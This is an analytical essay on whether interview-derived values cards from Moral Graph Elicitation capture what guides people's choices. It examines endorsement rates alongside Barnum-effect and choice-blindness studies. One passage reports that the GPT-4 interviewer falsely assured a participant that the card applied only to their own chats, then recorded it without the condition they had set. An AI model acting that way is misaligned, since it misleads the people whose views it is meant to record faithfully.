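# Testing whether interview-derived value statements capture what guides a person's choices

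## Values cards and what they claim about a person

A value articulation is a short written statement, based on an interview, of what a person cares about when choosing. Some research projects collect these statements, usually with a chatbot as the interviewer, so that AI systems can take account of what people value. At the end, the person reads the statement and approves it or asks for changes. Approval shows that the person found the statement acceptable, but it takes a different kind of test to find out whether the statement captures what guides their choices.

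The main case here is Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), a process the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, developed with a grant from OpenAI. The institute tried it in 2023 on 500 Americans, a sample that matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the method and results in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* MGE records each person's value as a values card, a fixed format with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to.

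### Why interview people about their values

A company that trains a language model has to decide which answers are good. A common approach is to pay workers to compare answers and to train the model towards the ones they prefer. But we can know what someone prefers without knowing why. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021), a draft that supplied most of the concepts behind MGE, gives the example of Janet, who takes a job at the fictitious Soulcrushingjobs.com because her children would otherwise go hungry. An economist who infers preferences from behaviour would correctly record that Janet preferred this job to her other options, but would learn very little about what she wants from work.

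People can instead state their values in their own words, but these statements can be vague. In Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, one widely supported principle was that the AI should be fun. As Klingefjord and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from a vote for such a principle what the voter values, or whether two voters mean the same thing by it. On divisive subjects people often offer slogans, and an interviewer can ask what lies behind them. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's report on the 2023 trial, gives the example of someone who wants ChatGPT to send a pregnant girl to the local religious leader. That is a rule, and the reason for it may be that the girl should have wise mentors in her life. Edelman relied on manual interviews in his 2021 draft and hoped for automated ones,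 which GPT-4 was able to conduct two years later.

### The interview step by step

The participant first picks one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to get a ten-year-old to behave when he refuses to do homework and spends all his time at the computer. The third is about the weapons that the January 6 rioters used. The instruction is the same for all three: "Say what you think should be considered in the response."

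The chatbot then usually begins by asking what the participant pays attention to when making a choice based on the value. If the answer is a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask about the underlying good, which is what the rule is meant to make possible. If the participant gets stuck, it may ask about a time when they lived by this value and what they paid attention to then. If no story comes to mind, it can ask what someone they admire would pay attention to.

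MGE next checks that the criteria are not merely instrumental. Suppose someone is choosing a restaurant where they can reconnect with a dear friend. They look for one that is open and allows an intimate conversation. MGE drops the opening hours, which have nothing to do with what the person cherishes, but keeps the intimacy because it is part of what the friendship means to them.

The 2024 paper covers this check in one sentence, but Edelman had already worked out how an interviewer could do it. The interviewer can ask why the criterion is wise. People who watch the road while driving give a single outcome, staying alive, as their reason, whereas people who have decided to be honest with friends tend to give scattered reasons and feel they are still discovering more. The interviewer can also ask whether the person would let a clone do it for them. A driver would presumably be glad to, but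 someone who sees openness as part of friendship would want to keep doing it in person.

A separate prompt then turns the surviving criteria into a card, which the participant can keep editing until satisfied. In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card. In a later stage, participants read generated stories about someone who moves from one value to another and judged whether that person had become wiser. Their answers link the cards into the "moral graph" that the method is named after. The median participant took 15 minutes to complete the whole process, including the stories.

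Two details of the drafting matter for testing the cards. First, the chatbot chooses the words, and according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 design post, *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, its wording makes it easier for people of different ideologies to embrace the same card. That helps a project seeking common ground, but it makes it harder to produce cards that fit only one person. Second, when a new card seemed to express the same value as an existing one, the software showed the participant the existing card, which the chatbot had first written for someone else.

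### What the paper means by a value

Klingefjord and colleagues define attentional policies as "Criteria that a person pays attention to when making a choice." The word "policy" comes from Edelman, who gives the example of someone making a witty remark among colleagues. The speaker chooses the remark over silence, but the remark was available only because they had decided long before to look for witty things to say. So an attentional policy affects which options a person considers, as well as which one they choose.

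An attentional policy is constitutive if the person considers following it part of living well, rather than merely a means to something else. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that are "often used together in a shared choice context". Under this definition, "honesty" does not name a value, because different people who decide to be honest look out for different things. The paper illustrates this with three cards, paraphrased here.

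| Title | Summary | What the person attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Match statements to the strength of the evidence and update readily | Doubts that come from the limits of one's methods; humility about the boundaries of one's understanding; the clarity of separating fact from speculation; a sense of purpose when counter-evidence refines a belief |
| Honest Exchange | Notice how one's words could mislead, and invite the other person's view | Precise phrasings; details that do justice to the topic; chances to admit the limits of one's knowledge; openings for the other person to share theirs |
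| Embodied Authenticity | Speak and act in line with one's authentic self, even when it is hard | Bodily sensations of openness or constriction; moments when words ring true or clash with an inner sense of truth; chances to speak from the heart; the settled feeling when words and actions agree |

If a friend asks about a rumour, someone who lives by Epistemic Humility will say how little they know, while someone who lives by Embodied Authenticity may say what feels true and leave out the caveats. This detail makes a card's claims about a person much easier to prove wrong than a bare word like "honesty". The institute's rule for pooling cards also compares them by how they guide people's choices and attention. The 2023 design post treats two cards as identical if they "would lead to the same choices in the same situation", and the 2024 paper requires that people who follow them pay attention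 to exactly the same things.

### Four claims that one card can make

When a participant approves the card Honest Exchange, the card might describe their past conversations, in which they watched for ways their words could mislead. It might be a prediction that they will do so next week, when a colleague asks for feedback. It might describe an ideal that they would like to be guided by but often forget. Or it might be a request that a chatbot watch for misleading phrasings, whatever the participant does in their own conversations.

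The Meaning Alignment Institute's writings support more than one of these readings. *Our Tech*, a description of its tools, makes a claim about actual choices when it says that the chatbot finds "real values that are at stake in their choices" and double-checks that it is not planting values in people's minds. The 2024 paper also relies on a person's history, arguing that a card is somewhat hard to fake because people learn a path of attention only by enacting the value regularly. Calling the criteria policies, and pooling cards by the choices they would lead to, implies a forecast. The paper's language about what a person wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish" fits an ideal at least as well.

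The institute, though, asked participants what ChatGPT should do, and the cards in the trial reflect this. One begins "ChatGPT should inspire and instill discipline." A parent could sincerely want ChatGPT to recommend sparking a child's curiosity and still, at eight in the evening, attend mostly to whether the homework is finished. Using the card to infer that parent's own choices assumes that people attend to the same things in their own lives as they want a chatbot to attend to when it advises a stranger. The trial did not test that assumption. Klingefjord and colleagues raise a related problem in their limitations section, where they describe the question as one about the values participants themselves would use in responding, and grant that the best values for a language model may differ from those for a human, for instance in therapy. Even on that description, the participant answers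 as an adviser rather than as the girl or parent who has to make the choice.

The questions about personal history narrow this gap somewhat because they cover the participant's own decisions. The paper includes one full transcript, which gives some idea of how much they help. The participant began by writing that an abortion would be murder. Asked for a difficult decision of their own, they recalled a time in college when they thought they were pregnant and would have had an abortion. They said that how scared and worried they had been stood out to them. They added that they had since matured in their faith and changed their mind.

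The card from this conversation is titled "Religious Adherence". It contains instructions for ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs and to attend to, among other things, feelings of "loyalty and blessing", words the participant had not used. The card is wrong as an account of the one decision the participant described, which they made out of fear and self-concern. It fits much better as an ideal, because the participant expected guidance from the Bible to help "if I remember" to look for it, which is how people talk about something they aspire to but do not always do.

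The participant objected to the card as a request about software, because they could not agree to ChatGPT encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith. The chatbot answered that the card concerned only this participant's own conversations with ChatGPT, and when the participant still refused, it gave much the same answer. This reassurance was wrong, because the project aimed at a single model for everybody. The participant then accepted the card "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot recorded it without that restriction. This is one conversation out of hundreds, and an unusual one, since the paper's automatic rating judged its opening message the most ideological of the answers on abortion. But it shows that a person can accept a card without agreeing to every claim in it.

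### Reliability, validity and specificity

A good values card would need to be reliable, valid and specific, like a good optician's prescription. A prescription is reliable if a second examination a week later leads to the same lenses. It is valid if it measures the correction the customer's eyes need, so that the customer can read the chart through the lenses. It is specific if it suits this customer better than other people's prescriptions would. Drugstore reading glasses help many people over fifty but are not specific to any of them. A customer's report that new glasses feel comfortable does not show whether the customer can read through them.

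For a values card, reliability means that the same interview, held again, would produce the same card. Validity means that the card describes what guides the person's choices, and specificity that it fits this person better than it fits others. Each property has a matching test:

- In a recognition test, people must pick their own card out of a set that also contains distractors, which are statements from other sources.
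- A retest repeats the interview after an interval and measures how far the two results agree.
- A prediction test asks someone, or a model, to use the card to predict held-out choices, meaning choices that the predictor has not seen, and compares the score with a baseline that makes no use of the card.

Researchers have to decide which claim they are testing before they run the prediction test, because a card may describe a person's ideal accurately yet predict their behaviour badly.

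The MGE paper reports none of these tests for its cards. Its evidence that the cards fit their owners comes from what participants said in a survey and when the institute showed them their cards. One step of the trial somewhat resembles a recognition test, but participants never had to say which card was theirs. The software picked six cards for their similarity to the participant's own value, some from the scenario the participant had chosen and some from the others, and the participant selected the ones that would be wise to apply. Participants chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the cards generalise to new situations. It may be, but the rates would also be similar if the cards were broad enough to suit almost any situation. The cards' similarity to the participant's own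 value would make them attractive whichever scenario they came from.

In 2021, Edelman had proposed something closer to a test. If someone claims a policy of being vulnerable with others, the interviewer can ask for recent occasions when they noticed a chance to be vulnerable, whether or not they took it. The person should also know when the policy doesn't apply, such as when giving directions to a stranger. In Janet's case, the interviewer would ask which options she had considered. She should have considered a wider variety if she was looking for ways to take responsibility for her family than if she was looking for any job that would feed the children. These questions would test the claim about history more rigorously than asking for approval does, although the answers still depend on what the person remembers and chooses to tell. Edelman also mentions purchase and click data as a possible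 source, and concedes that information of this kind is "much harder to verify" than revealed preference.

The institute's later work has gone in other directions. In a December 2024 post, the Meaning Alignment Institute presented WiseLLaMa-8B, a small language model it had trained on values written by another model, and tested the model by having 78 crowd workers evaluate its replies. The post leaves open how to tell whether values guided an action. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) again presents MGE as a worked example, and lists as an open question whether values elicited this way can reliably guide AI agents in ways users would endorse.

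Two projects from 2025 could have produced data on people's choices to compare with their stated values. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* announced a 200-person pilot of a scheme that pays suppliers according to the benefit they deliver. Two months later, *Looking for testers for a Social App* described an app that asks what would be meaningful to do with a friend and then suggests activities. The institute's list of posts up to February 2026 includes no results from either project and no study comparing values cards with their owners' later choices. Its *Research Applications* doesn't include such a study among current and planned projects either.

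Testing whether a profile predicts a person's choices need not take much effort. For *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), a different group of researchers had people play a role-playing game about privacy and built a moral profile of each player from it. A few days later, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a café to get half off their next purchase. The researchers then compared these answers with a GPT model's predictions from the profiles.

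## What the reported endorsement rates measured

Most of the published evidence that values cards fit their owners comes from endorsement rates, the share of participants who say that a statement, or the process behind it, represents them well. The rates for MGE are high, but participants answered several different questions, and the best-known figures don't isolate what people thought of their own card. Those figures therefore don't show that about nine in ten people got an accurate card.

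| Figure | What participants did or judged | Who | When | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Finished the interview with a card | All participants | During the interview | Having a card |
| 89.1% | Probably: "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" | All participants | In a survey afterwards | 4 or 5 on a five-point scale |
| 89% | Whether their card had a fair place in the moral graph | All participants, or only those whose card lost to a "wiser" one | Afterwards | Agreeing |
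| 95% | Whether a merged card represented them well | People whose card the software had matched to an existing one | On seeing the card, or afterwards | Feeling well represented |
| 38.2% and 38.3% | Which cards would be wise to apply | All participants | Between the interview and the stories | Selecting the card |

### Getting a card and feeling represented

The 97% is a completion rate. Klingefjord and colleagues use it to show that the right questions can lead almost anyone to a card, even someone who begins with a slogan like "Abortion is murder". This is an achievement, since most people aren't used to talking about what they attend to. But GPT-4 can write a plausible card from almost any conversation, and participants had to settle on one before moving on. According to Prolific (2024), the platform that recruited them, the chatbot presented a "final value" after around five questions.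 Paid participants who found that value roughly right had little reason to keep working toward a better one.

The 89.1% figure sounds more like a rating of the card. Klingefjord and colleagues write in their abstract that this share of participants "felt well represented by the process", but they don't specify which survey question the number comes from. It most likely comes from the question in the table about the values a participant "submitted and voted for", which includes other people's values as well as the participant's own. Someone who has just picked out several cards as wise is unlikely to deny that those cards express what they care about, so a participant whose own card was mediocre could still honestly answer 5.

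Answers of 4 and 5 both counted as agreement, so the same 89.1% could come from a group in which most people were fully satisfied or from one in which most people found the values about right. With 500 answers, the sampling error is less than three percentage points either way, but a larger sample wouldn't separate these two cases. The difference matters for specificity because people would also answer "about right" if their card suited a great many others.

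It is also unclear which part of the card people had in mind. In a talk on the method, Klingefjord and colleagues told the audience to ignore a card's title and description, which are generated and "not super important", and to look at the attentional policies below them. Participants did not get this advice. Someone could approve the card "Honest Exchange" because they like the title, without considering whether they actually look for openings for the other person to speak. A separate question about each attentional policy would have revealed this.

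Klingefjord and colleagues also use the survey to check whether the chatbot alienated people with strong ideological views. They had a language model rate each participant's opening message for ideology from 1 to 5, and found no correlation between this rating and how well participants felt the values expressed what they cared about. This is decent evidence that ideological participants didn't feel the chatbot was trying to convert them, but weak evidence that the cards were accurate, because there would also be no correlation if nearly everyone gave a high answer regardless of what their card contained.

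The remaining survey results are about the experience of taking part. The Meaning Alignment Institute reported in 2023 that 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. According to the later paper, 70.3% said they learned something about other people's values and 75.2% said they gained respect for the other participants. The 71% figure makes it harder to defend using the cards to describe how people chose before the interview. If the interview changed people's idea of what mattered to them, a card might accurately record their views afterward but poorly describe how they had chosen before.

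### Two accounts of the other 89%

Klingefjord and colleagues also report a separate figure of 89%, which is easy to confuse with the 89.1%, and they describe it in two ways. In the main text, they say they showed participants their own value between two neighbours in the moral graph, one that others had voted wiser and one less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, they say they asked only the people who had articulated a "less wise value", and 89% of them endorsed the winning value over their own.

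These can't both describe the same question, because supporters of a losing candidate can think an election was fair without preferring the winner. It is also unclear how many people answered. According to Prolific's account, participants saw their place in the graph on the last screen, but only if their value was part of it, so some may have had no position to judge. If participants answered on that screen, early ones must have judged an unfinished graph, since later participants had yet to add to it.

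If the main text is right, the figure measures approval of the ranking of the cards, and a person could approve of the ranking while thinking that their own card described them badly. If the appendix is right, most people in the group ranked somebody else's card above the one they had just approved. That preference is hardly evidence that the original card captured what guides the person, though it may well be moral learning, as Klingefjord and colleagues would see it.

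### Approval of cards written for other people

Testing whether cards are specific to their owners requires a false acceptance rate, which is the share of people who accept a statement as their own when it was not derived from them. Two results from the trial seem like they might provide this rate.

The more promising of the two rates comes from participants who saw an existing card, called a merged card, in place of a new one of their own. They rated how well the card represented what they cared about, and Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% felt well represented.

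Many participants must have ended up with a card that the chatbot had first written for someone else. The trial had 500 participants and ended with 85 distinct cards. If each person who finished the interview submitted one card, and the graph kept every distinct card, this happened to about 400 of the roughly 485 people who finished. The 95% therefore shows that a card can satisfy a person without containing anything from their own interview.

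In 95% of cases, people accepted a merged card that the software had chosen as a near copy of their own. One of the software's criteria for merging two cards was that the person who wrote one "would feel the other card captures what they care about fully", so each merge was a prediction that the person would accept the merged card. The 95% isn't a false acceptance rate, because accepting a card was no mistake if the match was good. To measure false acceptance, the institute would have had to show people cards that the software had *not* matched to them and ask the same question.

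Klingefjord and colleagues believe that they could raise the 95% to 99%, for instance by using the approval data to adjust how the software measures similarity between cards. That would make the merging smoother, but training the software on approvals could also select for cards that almost everyone approves. The endorsement rate would then rise while the cards became less specific.

The other result comes from a vote on which cards would be wise to apply. Cards from other scenarios did as well as cards from the participant's own scenario. Both rates are votes per showing of a card, so they don't mean that 38% of people accepted a stranger's card. Each participant saw six cards, drawn only from the twelve with the best voting record and the twelve newest. Most importantly, participants who voted for a card as wise were not claiming that it described them.

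People can find a value wise without living by it. In Clearer Thinking's *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), the podcast host Spencer Greenberg asked Edelman whether people can appreciate values they don't hold strongly themselves. Edelman agreed, and added that a value may play a small role in someone's life because of their circumstances, as the values of parenting do for people without children. When they later discussed people who find security meaningful and people who find daring meaningful, Edelman thought nearly everyone would recognise something of each in their own life, though in different amounts.

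If Edelman is right about the amounts, asking people whether they accept a card is a poor way to tell them apart. A cautious person and a daring one could both approve a card about jumping into the unknown, each supporting it with a true story, and still make opposite choices about leaving a secure job.

*AI and My Values* (2026), a later study of profiles that a language model drew from people's chats, included a comparison that MGE lacked. Participants rated answers from simulated personas without knowing which was which. One persona used the participant's own conversation history, one was built to be the participant's opposite, one used values from a separate baseline measure, and one was random. A researcher can therefore compare the rating of a person's own profile with the ratings of the opposite and random ones, instead of judging whether 4 out of 5 is a good score by itself.

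### The comparison with pol.is

The institute did compare MGE with pol.is, the voting platform behind Collective Constitutional AI, in two studies of 300 participants each, again representative of the US. One study repeated Collective Constitutional AI's request to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and started from the same 25 statements. The other used MGE's abortion question and started from 25 opening messages that participants had typed to the MGE chatbot. MGE scored higher on every question that Klingefjord and colleagues considered relevant to legitimacy.

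These studies help rule out the possibility that endorsement rates were high because people on Prolific approve of anything to do with AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a summary of the ten projects the company funded, gave some reason to suspect this. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with more support for how AI models behave. But such optimism should have raised the pol.is scores too, so it can't easily explain why MGE did better.

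The abortion study is the more useful comparison because the subject was the same and the statements came from MGE's own participants, but the two groups had very different experiences. MGE participants talked about their own lives with an attentive interviewer and then received a card they could edit. People might well feel better represented after that than after voting on a list of slogans, even if the card was unremarkable. Separating the effect of the card from the effect of the conversation would require giving everyone the same interview and varying the card.

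A reader raised a broader version of this point in a comment on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the project's announcement on the forum LessWrong, asking whether the team had collected data on how sensible changes to the process affect the results. Such data would be valuable because if a hurried interview with a careless prompt also led to 89% endorsement, the rate would be almost no evidence of the cards' quality. A sharp drop would show that participants notice when a card is bad.

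### One acceptance in detail

A single acceptance can involve several different questions. In the transcript for the card "Religious Adherence", from the participant who did not want ChatGPT to encourage other faiths, the chatbot asked for approval of something different each of the three times it asked.

The first question covered both what the participant valued and what they would like ChatGPT to pay attention to. They answered "Yes exactly", provided that the user was a Christian. When asked next whether they were satisfied with the card as it stood, they said no. The participant accepted the card only after the third question, which was limited to their own interactions with ChatGPT, and the condition still applied.

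This participant counts towards the 97% because they reached a card. Klingefjord and colleagues present the dialogue as a successful example of gathering a person's constitutive attentional policies. But the card still reads "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs", which applies whatever those beliefs are. The participant had rejected that position three times, twice by adding a condition and once outright.

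The missing condition was also the most distinctive part of the participant's view. Editing it out made the card acceptable to more people, since many religious and secular people could accept helping users to follow their own faith, but far fewer would limit that help to Christians. It also made the card a worse guide to what this participant wanted. Someone who had only the card would predict that the participant wants ChatGPT to support a Muslim who asks for help with keeping Ramadan, which the participant had rejected.

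One transcript can't show how common this is. A researcher could find out fairly easily by counting how often people in the conversations attached a condition to their approval and checking whether the final card contained it.

### How far an acceptance should move belief

Suppose a researcher randomly gives half of the participants their own card and the other half a stranger's, without telling them which. If a participant accepts the card, how likely is it to be their own?

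The answer depends on two acceptance rates. In terms of odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, the rule is:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (acceptance rate for own cards ÷ acceptance rate for others' cards)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Half of the cards are the participants' own, so the odds before are 1 to 1. The calculation uses 89% as the acceptance rate for participants' own cards, which is generous to MGE because the survey question probably wasn't about the card alone. The trial provides no acceptance rate for strangers' cards, so the two values used here, 80% and 30%, are hypothetical.

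If people accept strangers' cards 80% of the time, then among 100 people shown their own card and 100 shown a stranger's, 89 of the first group and 80 of the second will accept. The chance that an accepted card belongs to the person is then about 53% (89 out of 169), barely better than the 50% chance before they responded. If people accept strangers' cards only 30% of the time, the chance rises to about 75% (89 out of 119).

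The same 89% endorsement rate can be nearly worthless or fairly informative, depending on how often people would accept a stranger's card, which nobody measured. Raising the endorsement rate wouldn't help much. Even if everyone accepted their own card, an 80% acceptance rate for strangers' cards would keep the chance that an accepted card is the person's own at about 56%. A project that wants more informative endorsements should work on getting people to reject cards that aren't theirs.

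The higher of the two hypothetical rates is plausible because psychologists have found that people tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions of themselves as accurate (the Barnum effect) and sometimes defend choices they never made (choice blindness). But a values card is more detailed than a horoscope, and the participant in the transcript firmly objected to a card that was wrong in one respect. The true rate would also depend on whose cards the researcher used. A person who chose the abortion question would probably find it easier to reject a card about disciplining children than someone else's card about abortion.

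The calculation measures only how specific a card is to its owner. An owner could accept a card that everybody else rejects and still rarely follow the ideal it describes.

### Endorsement as evidence of consent

The institute could reply that it never meant the survey to test accuracy, and this is largely fair. Klingefjord and colleagues discuss most of these figures under the heading of legitimacy. In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal for the work that followed, Klingefjord calls an approach legitimate if participants and users of the resulting model agree that it operates on a fair selection of human values. When the aim is agreement, asking people whether they agree is the right method. Edelman's draft list of questions for evaluating such processes, *Democratic Process Analysis Questions*, has the same purpose. The questions include whether participants enjoyed the process, whether they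 would recommend it and whether the right group of people took part.

Consent also matters, whether or not a card is accurate. If a project will use a card on someone's behalf, that person should have a chance to read it and object first. A card that predicted someone's choices perfectly would still be a bad basis for deciding how an AI should treat them if they found it repugnant.

The endorsement rates also provide some evidence of accuracy, because they could have been low. If half of the participants had said that the values didn't express what they cared about, it would have been hard to argue that the cards were accurate. MGE passed a check that a clumsy interviewer might have failed. In the shuffled-card example, a refusal is more informative than an acceptance. It lowers the chance that the card is the person's own from 50% to about 14% with the hypothetical 30% rate, and to about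 35% with the 80% rate. It would be useful to know what the roughly one in ten participants who didn't agree found wrong, since they are the people most likely to have noticed a real error.

However, the figures are evidence of consent only to what participants had seen. The institute noted in its 2023 report that people had judged only the process and had not used a model trained on the moral graph. It expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences that some of them disliked. The 2024 paper also concedes that full legitimacy would depend on what people think of the resulting models' behaviour. For example, the participant who accepted "Religious Adherence" only for fellow Christians would have had good reason to complain if a model trained on that card had encouraged a Buddhist in their faith.

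## Why people accept statements that are not specifically theirs

No one has measured how often people accept a stranger's values card, but psychologists have run similar experiments. In some, they gave every participant the same personality sketch, and in others they secretly changed participants' answers to see who would notice. Participants often accepted about half of the false material, and sometimes nearly all of it.

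### One sketch for 39 students

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes an experiment that the psychologist Bertram Forer ran on his introductory psychology class. Thirty-nine students took his personality test, which covered things like hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were the same, so Forer had the students sit two seats apart. The sketch contained 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Another described the reader as sociable at times and reserved at others.

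Before Forer revealed the trick, the students rated how well the sketch captured the basic characteristics of their personality, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for a mean of about 4.3. They also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and on average accepted 10.2 of the 13. They rated the test itself just as highly, with only one rating below 4, even though Forer had not used their answers.

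The students had more doubts about individual statements than their overall ratings suggest. Only two accepted all 13, so at least 14 of the 16 who called the sketch perfect had rejected or doubted part of it. Of the 39 students, 38 agreed that they were self-critical, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but the number they accepted had no significant relationship to their ratings of the test. The harshest critic accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the test a 4.

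Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead more than judgements of specific statements. Once people find enough statements that fit them, they accept the whole description and then the method that supposedly produced it. This is a problem for MGE's 89% endorsement rate, which probably comes from a single overall question.

Forer criticized "personal validation", his term for checking a claim about a client by asking the client whether it is right. He argued that everyone has nearly every psychological trait to some degree, and that people differ in how strong each trait is. A statement that leaves out the strength can therefore be true of someone without distinguishing them from anyone else. To notice this, clients would have to know how they compare with other people, and most don't. When a night-club graphologist told Forer that handwriting analysis was scientific because clients confirmed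 the readings, he replied that a psychologist could get the same confirmation blindfolded. He thought better evidence would come from confirming a variety of predictions that differ from one client to the next.

### What makes a description easy to accept

Psychologists now call this tendency the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who tried to have a little something for everybody. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed the experiments that followed Forer's, most of which used students. People accept a description more readily if it is general, if it is favourable, and if they believe someone made it for them. In a 1972 experiment by Snyder and Larson, participants rated a general sketch more accurate when they thought it came from their own test results than when they thought it described people in general. Most later studies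 agreed, although a few found only a weak trend. It mattered little whether a computer or a psychologist had supposedly analysed the test.

Values cards have two of these features by design. They are favourable because MGE keeps only the criteria that a person sees as part of living well. The card Honest Exchange, for example, includes chances to admit the limits of one's knowledge. Some people look for chances to shift blame onto a colleague, but a card is unlikely to include those. Participants also have good reason to think that a card was made for them, since the chatbot has just interviewed them.

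It is harder to say how general the cards are. Almost anyone who considers themselves honest could accept most of Honest Exchange. That card also doesn't specify degree, an omission Forer criticized in personality sketches. But Embodied Authenticity is about paying attention to bodily sensations of openness or constriction, and someone who has never done this before speaking could easily reject it.

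The best reason to expect cards to do better is that they start from a person's own stories, whereas Forer's sketch existed before anyone took the test. Suppose a parent remembers putting homework aside to ask what their son was building on the computer. A card about noticing moments of curiosity in a child would refer to something this parent did, and a parent who had never done anything like it might well object. Dickson and Kelly's review partly supports this. They reject the idea that people who accept Barnum statements are simply gullible, because many of the statements do fit and people have nothing to compare them with. When feedback is specific, people can often easily tell whether it is true; few would agree, for example, that they have one brown eye and one grey.

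How much this helps depends on how much of the story ends up in the card. MGE merged similar cards, so the average card in its trial covered about six people. That is much more specific than one sketch for a whole class, but less specific than the stories must have been.

People can also judge specificity if asked. In a 1977 study by Greene that Dickson and Kelly describe, students called a general sketch accurate but didn't think it described them as unique individuals, and realised it would fit their classmates equally well. Harris and Greene (1984) compared a Barnum sketch with genuine results from a personality inventory and the reverse of those results. Students rated the Barnum sketch as more accurate than the genuine results, but less individual. This supports the worry that selecting cards by approval would make them more generic.

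### Defending a choice one did not make

People accept Barnum statements partly because the statements are true of them. This doesn't explain choice blindness, in which people accept something that contradicts what they said a few minutes earlier. In these experiments, a person makes a choice, and the experimenter secretly swaps it for an option the person turned down, then asks why they chose it. Many people don't notice the swap and give reasons for choosing the option they had rejected.

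Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried this with the moral attitudes of 160 people recruited in a park. Participants rated their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden from monitoring e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism. When participants folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, a slip of paper with the original wording of some statements stuck there, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter had participants read the reversed statement aloud, repeated their apparent position back to them, and asked them to explain it.

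Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, even counting people who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view. People with stronger opinions caught more reversals, but participants still missed 31% of the reversals when their original answer was at the very end of the scale.

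People may not be more likely to catch errors about the things that matter most to them. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a study of 118 people's political attitudes, an attitude's extremity predicted whether the person would correct a swap, but its centrality to them and their commitment to it did not. So asking participants how important a card is to them may not reveal which endorsements to trust.

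In a March 2026 experiment closer to the work of training AI, *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people on Prolific each read 20 pairs of AI responses and pick the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, Wu used the next page to show participants the response they had rejected, tell them they had selected it, and ask for their reasons. Participants detected only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant who had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer then praised the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

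The reasons participants wrote fitted the response they had originally chosen in 69 of the 200 cases, fitted the swapped response in 42, and were too vague to fit either in 71. Language models sorted the reasons, with manual checks, so the exact split is somewhat uncertain. But it suggests that many participants who raised no objection were still guided by their first choice, and that fewer clearly defended the swapped response than the 9% detection rate would lead one to expect.

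Other experiments also suggest that the original view often survives. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, most participants could still reproduce their original ratings of how sympathetic they found someone, and those who had missed a swap were as accurate as those who had caught it. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), conducted in Argentina, found that people were less confident about swapped answers even when they hadn't noticed the swap.

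These experiments show that people would miss many errors in their cards, but not that the cards contain many errors. A chatbot summarising an interview will rarely reverse someone's view. It is more likely to exaggerate the view or tidy it up, and people seem especially bad at correcting changes that flatter them. In the doctoral thesis *Flexibility is the Key to Stability* (Ambrus, 2023), 535 people ranked themselves on personality traits and then saw altered versions of some rankings. They left most of the alterations in place, and accepted flattering ones more readily than unflattering ones.

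### How long an accepted swap lasts

Accepting a false statement can also change what a person believes. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, ran two experiments with 140 and 232 participants, who rated political statements on a tablet from 0 to 100. The software then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. Participants went over these and two unaltered answers with an experimenter. They could press a button to change any answer that looked wrong, but they accepted about half of the altered ones. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and once more after a week.

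The table gives the share of answers that had moved to the side opposite the person's original view, with the first experiment listed before the second.

| Type of answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped and accepted | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Swapped and corrected | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Not swapped | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

Part of the gap between accepted and untouched answers may arise because people were less confident about the answers whose swaps they accepted, and such opinions might have drifted more anyway. It is fairer to compare all the swapped answers, corrected or not, with the untouched ones, because the software chose at random which answers to swap. On that comparison, the swaps moved attitudes by 12 or 13 points after a few minutes and by about 5 to 7 points after a week. This effect is modest, but impressive for a single false answer that only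 the participant argued for.

Giving reasons made the effect stronger. All participants had to confirm their answers, and half also had to explain them. After accepting a swap, those who gave explanations moved about 10 points further than those who only confirmed.

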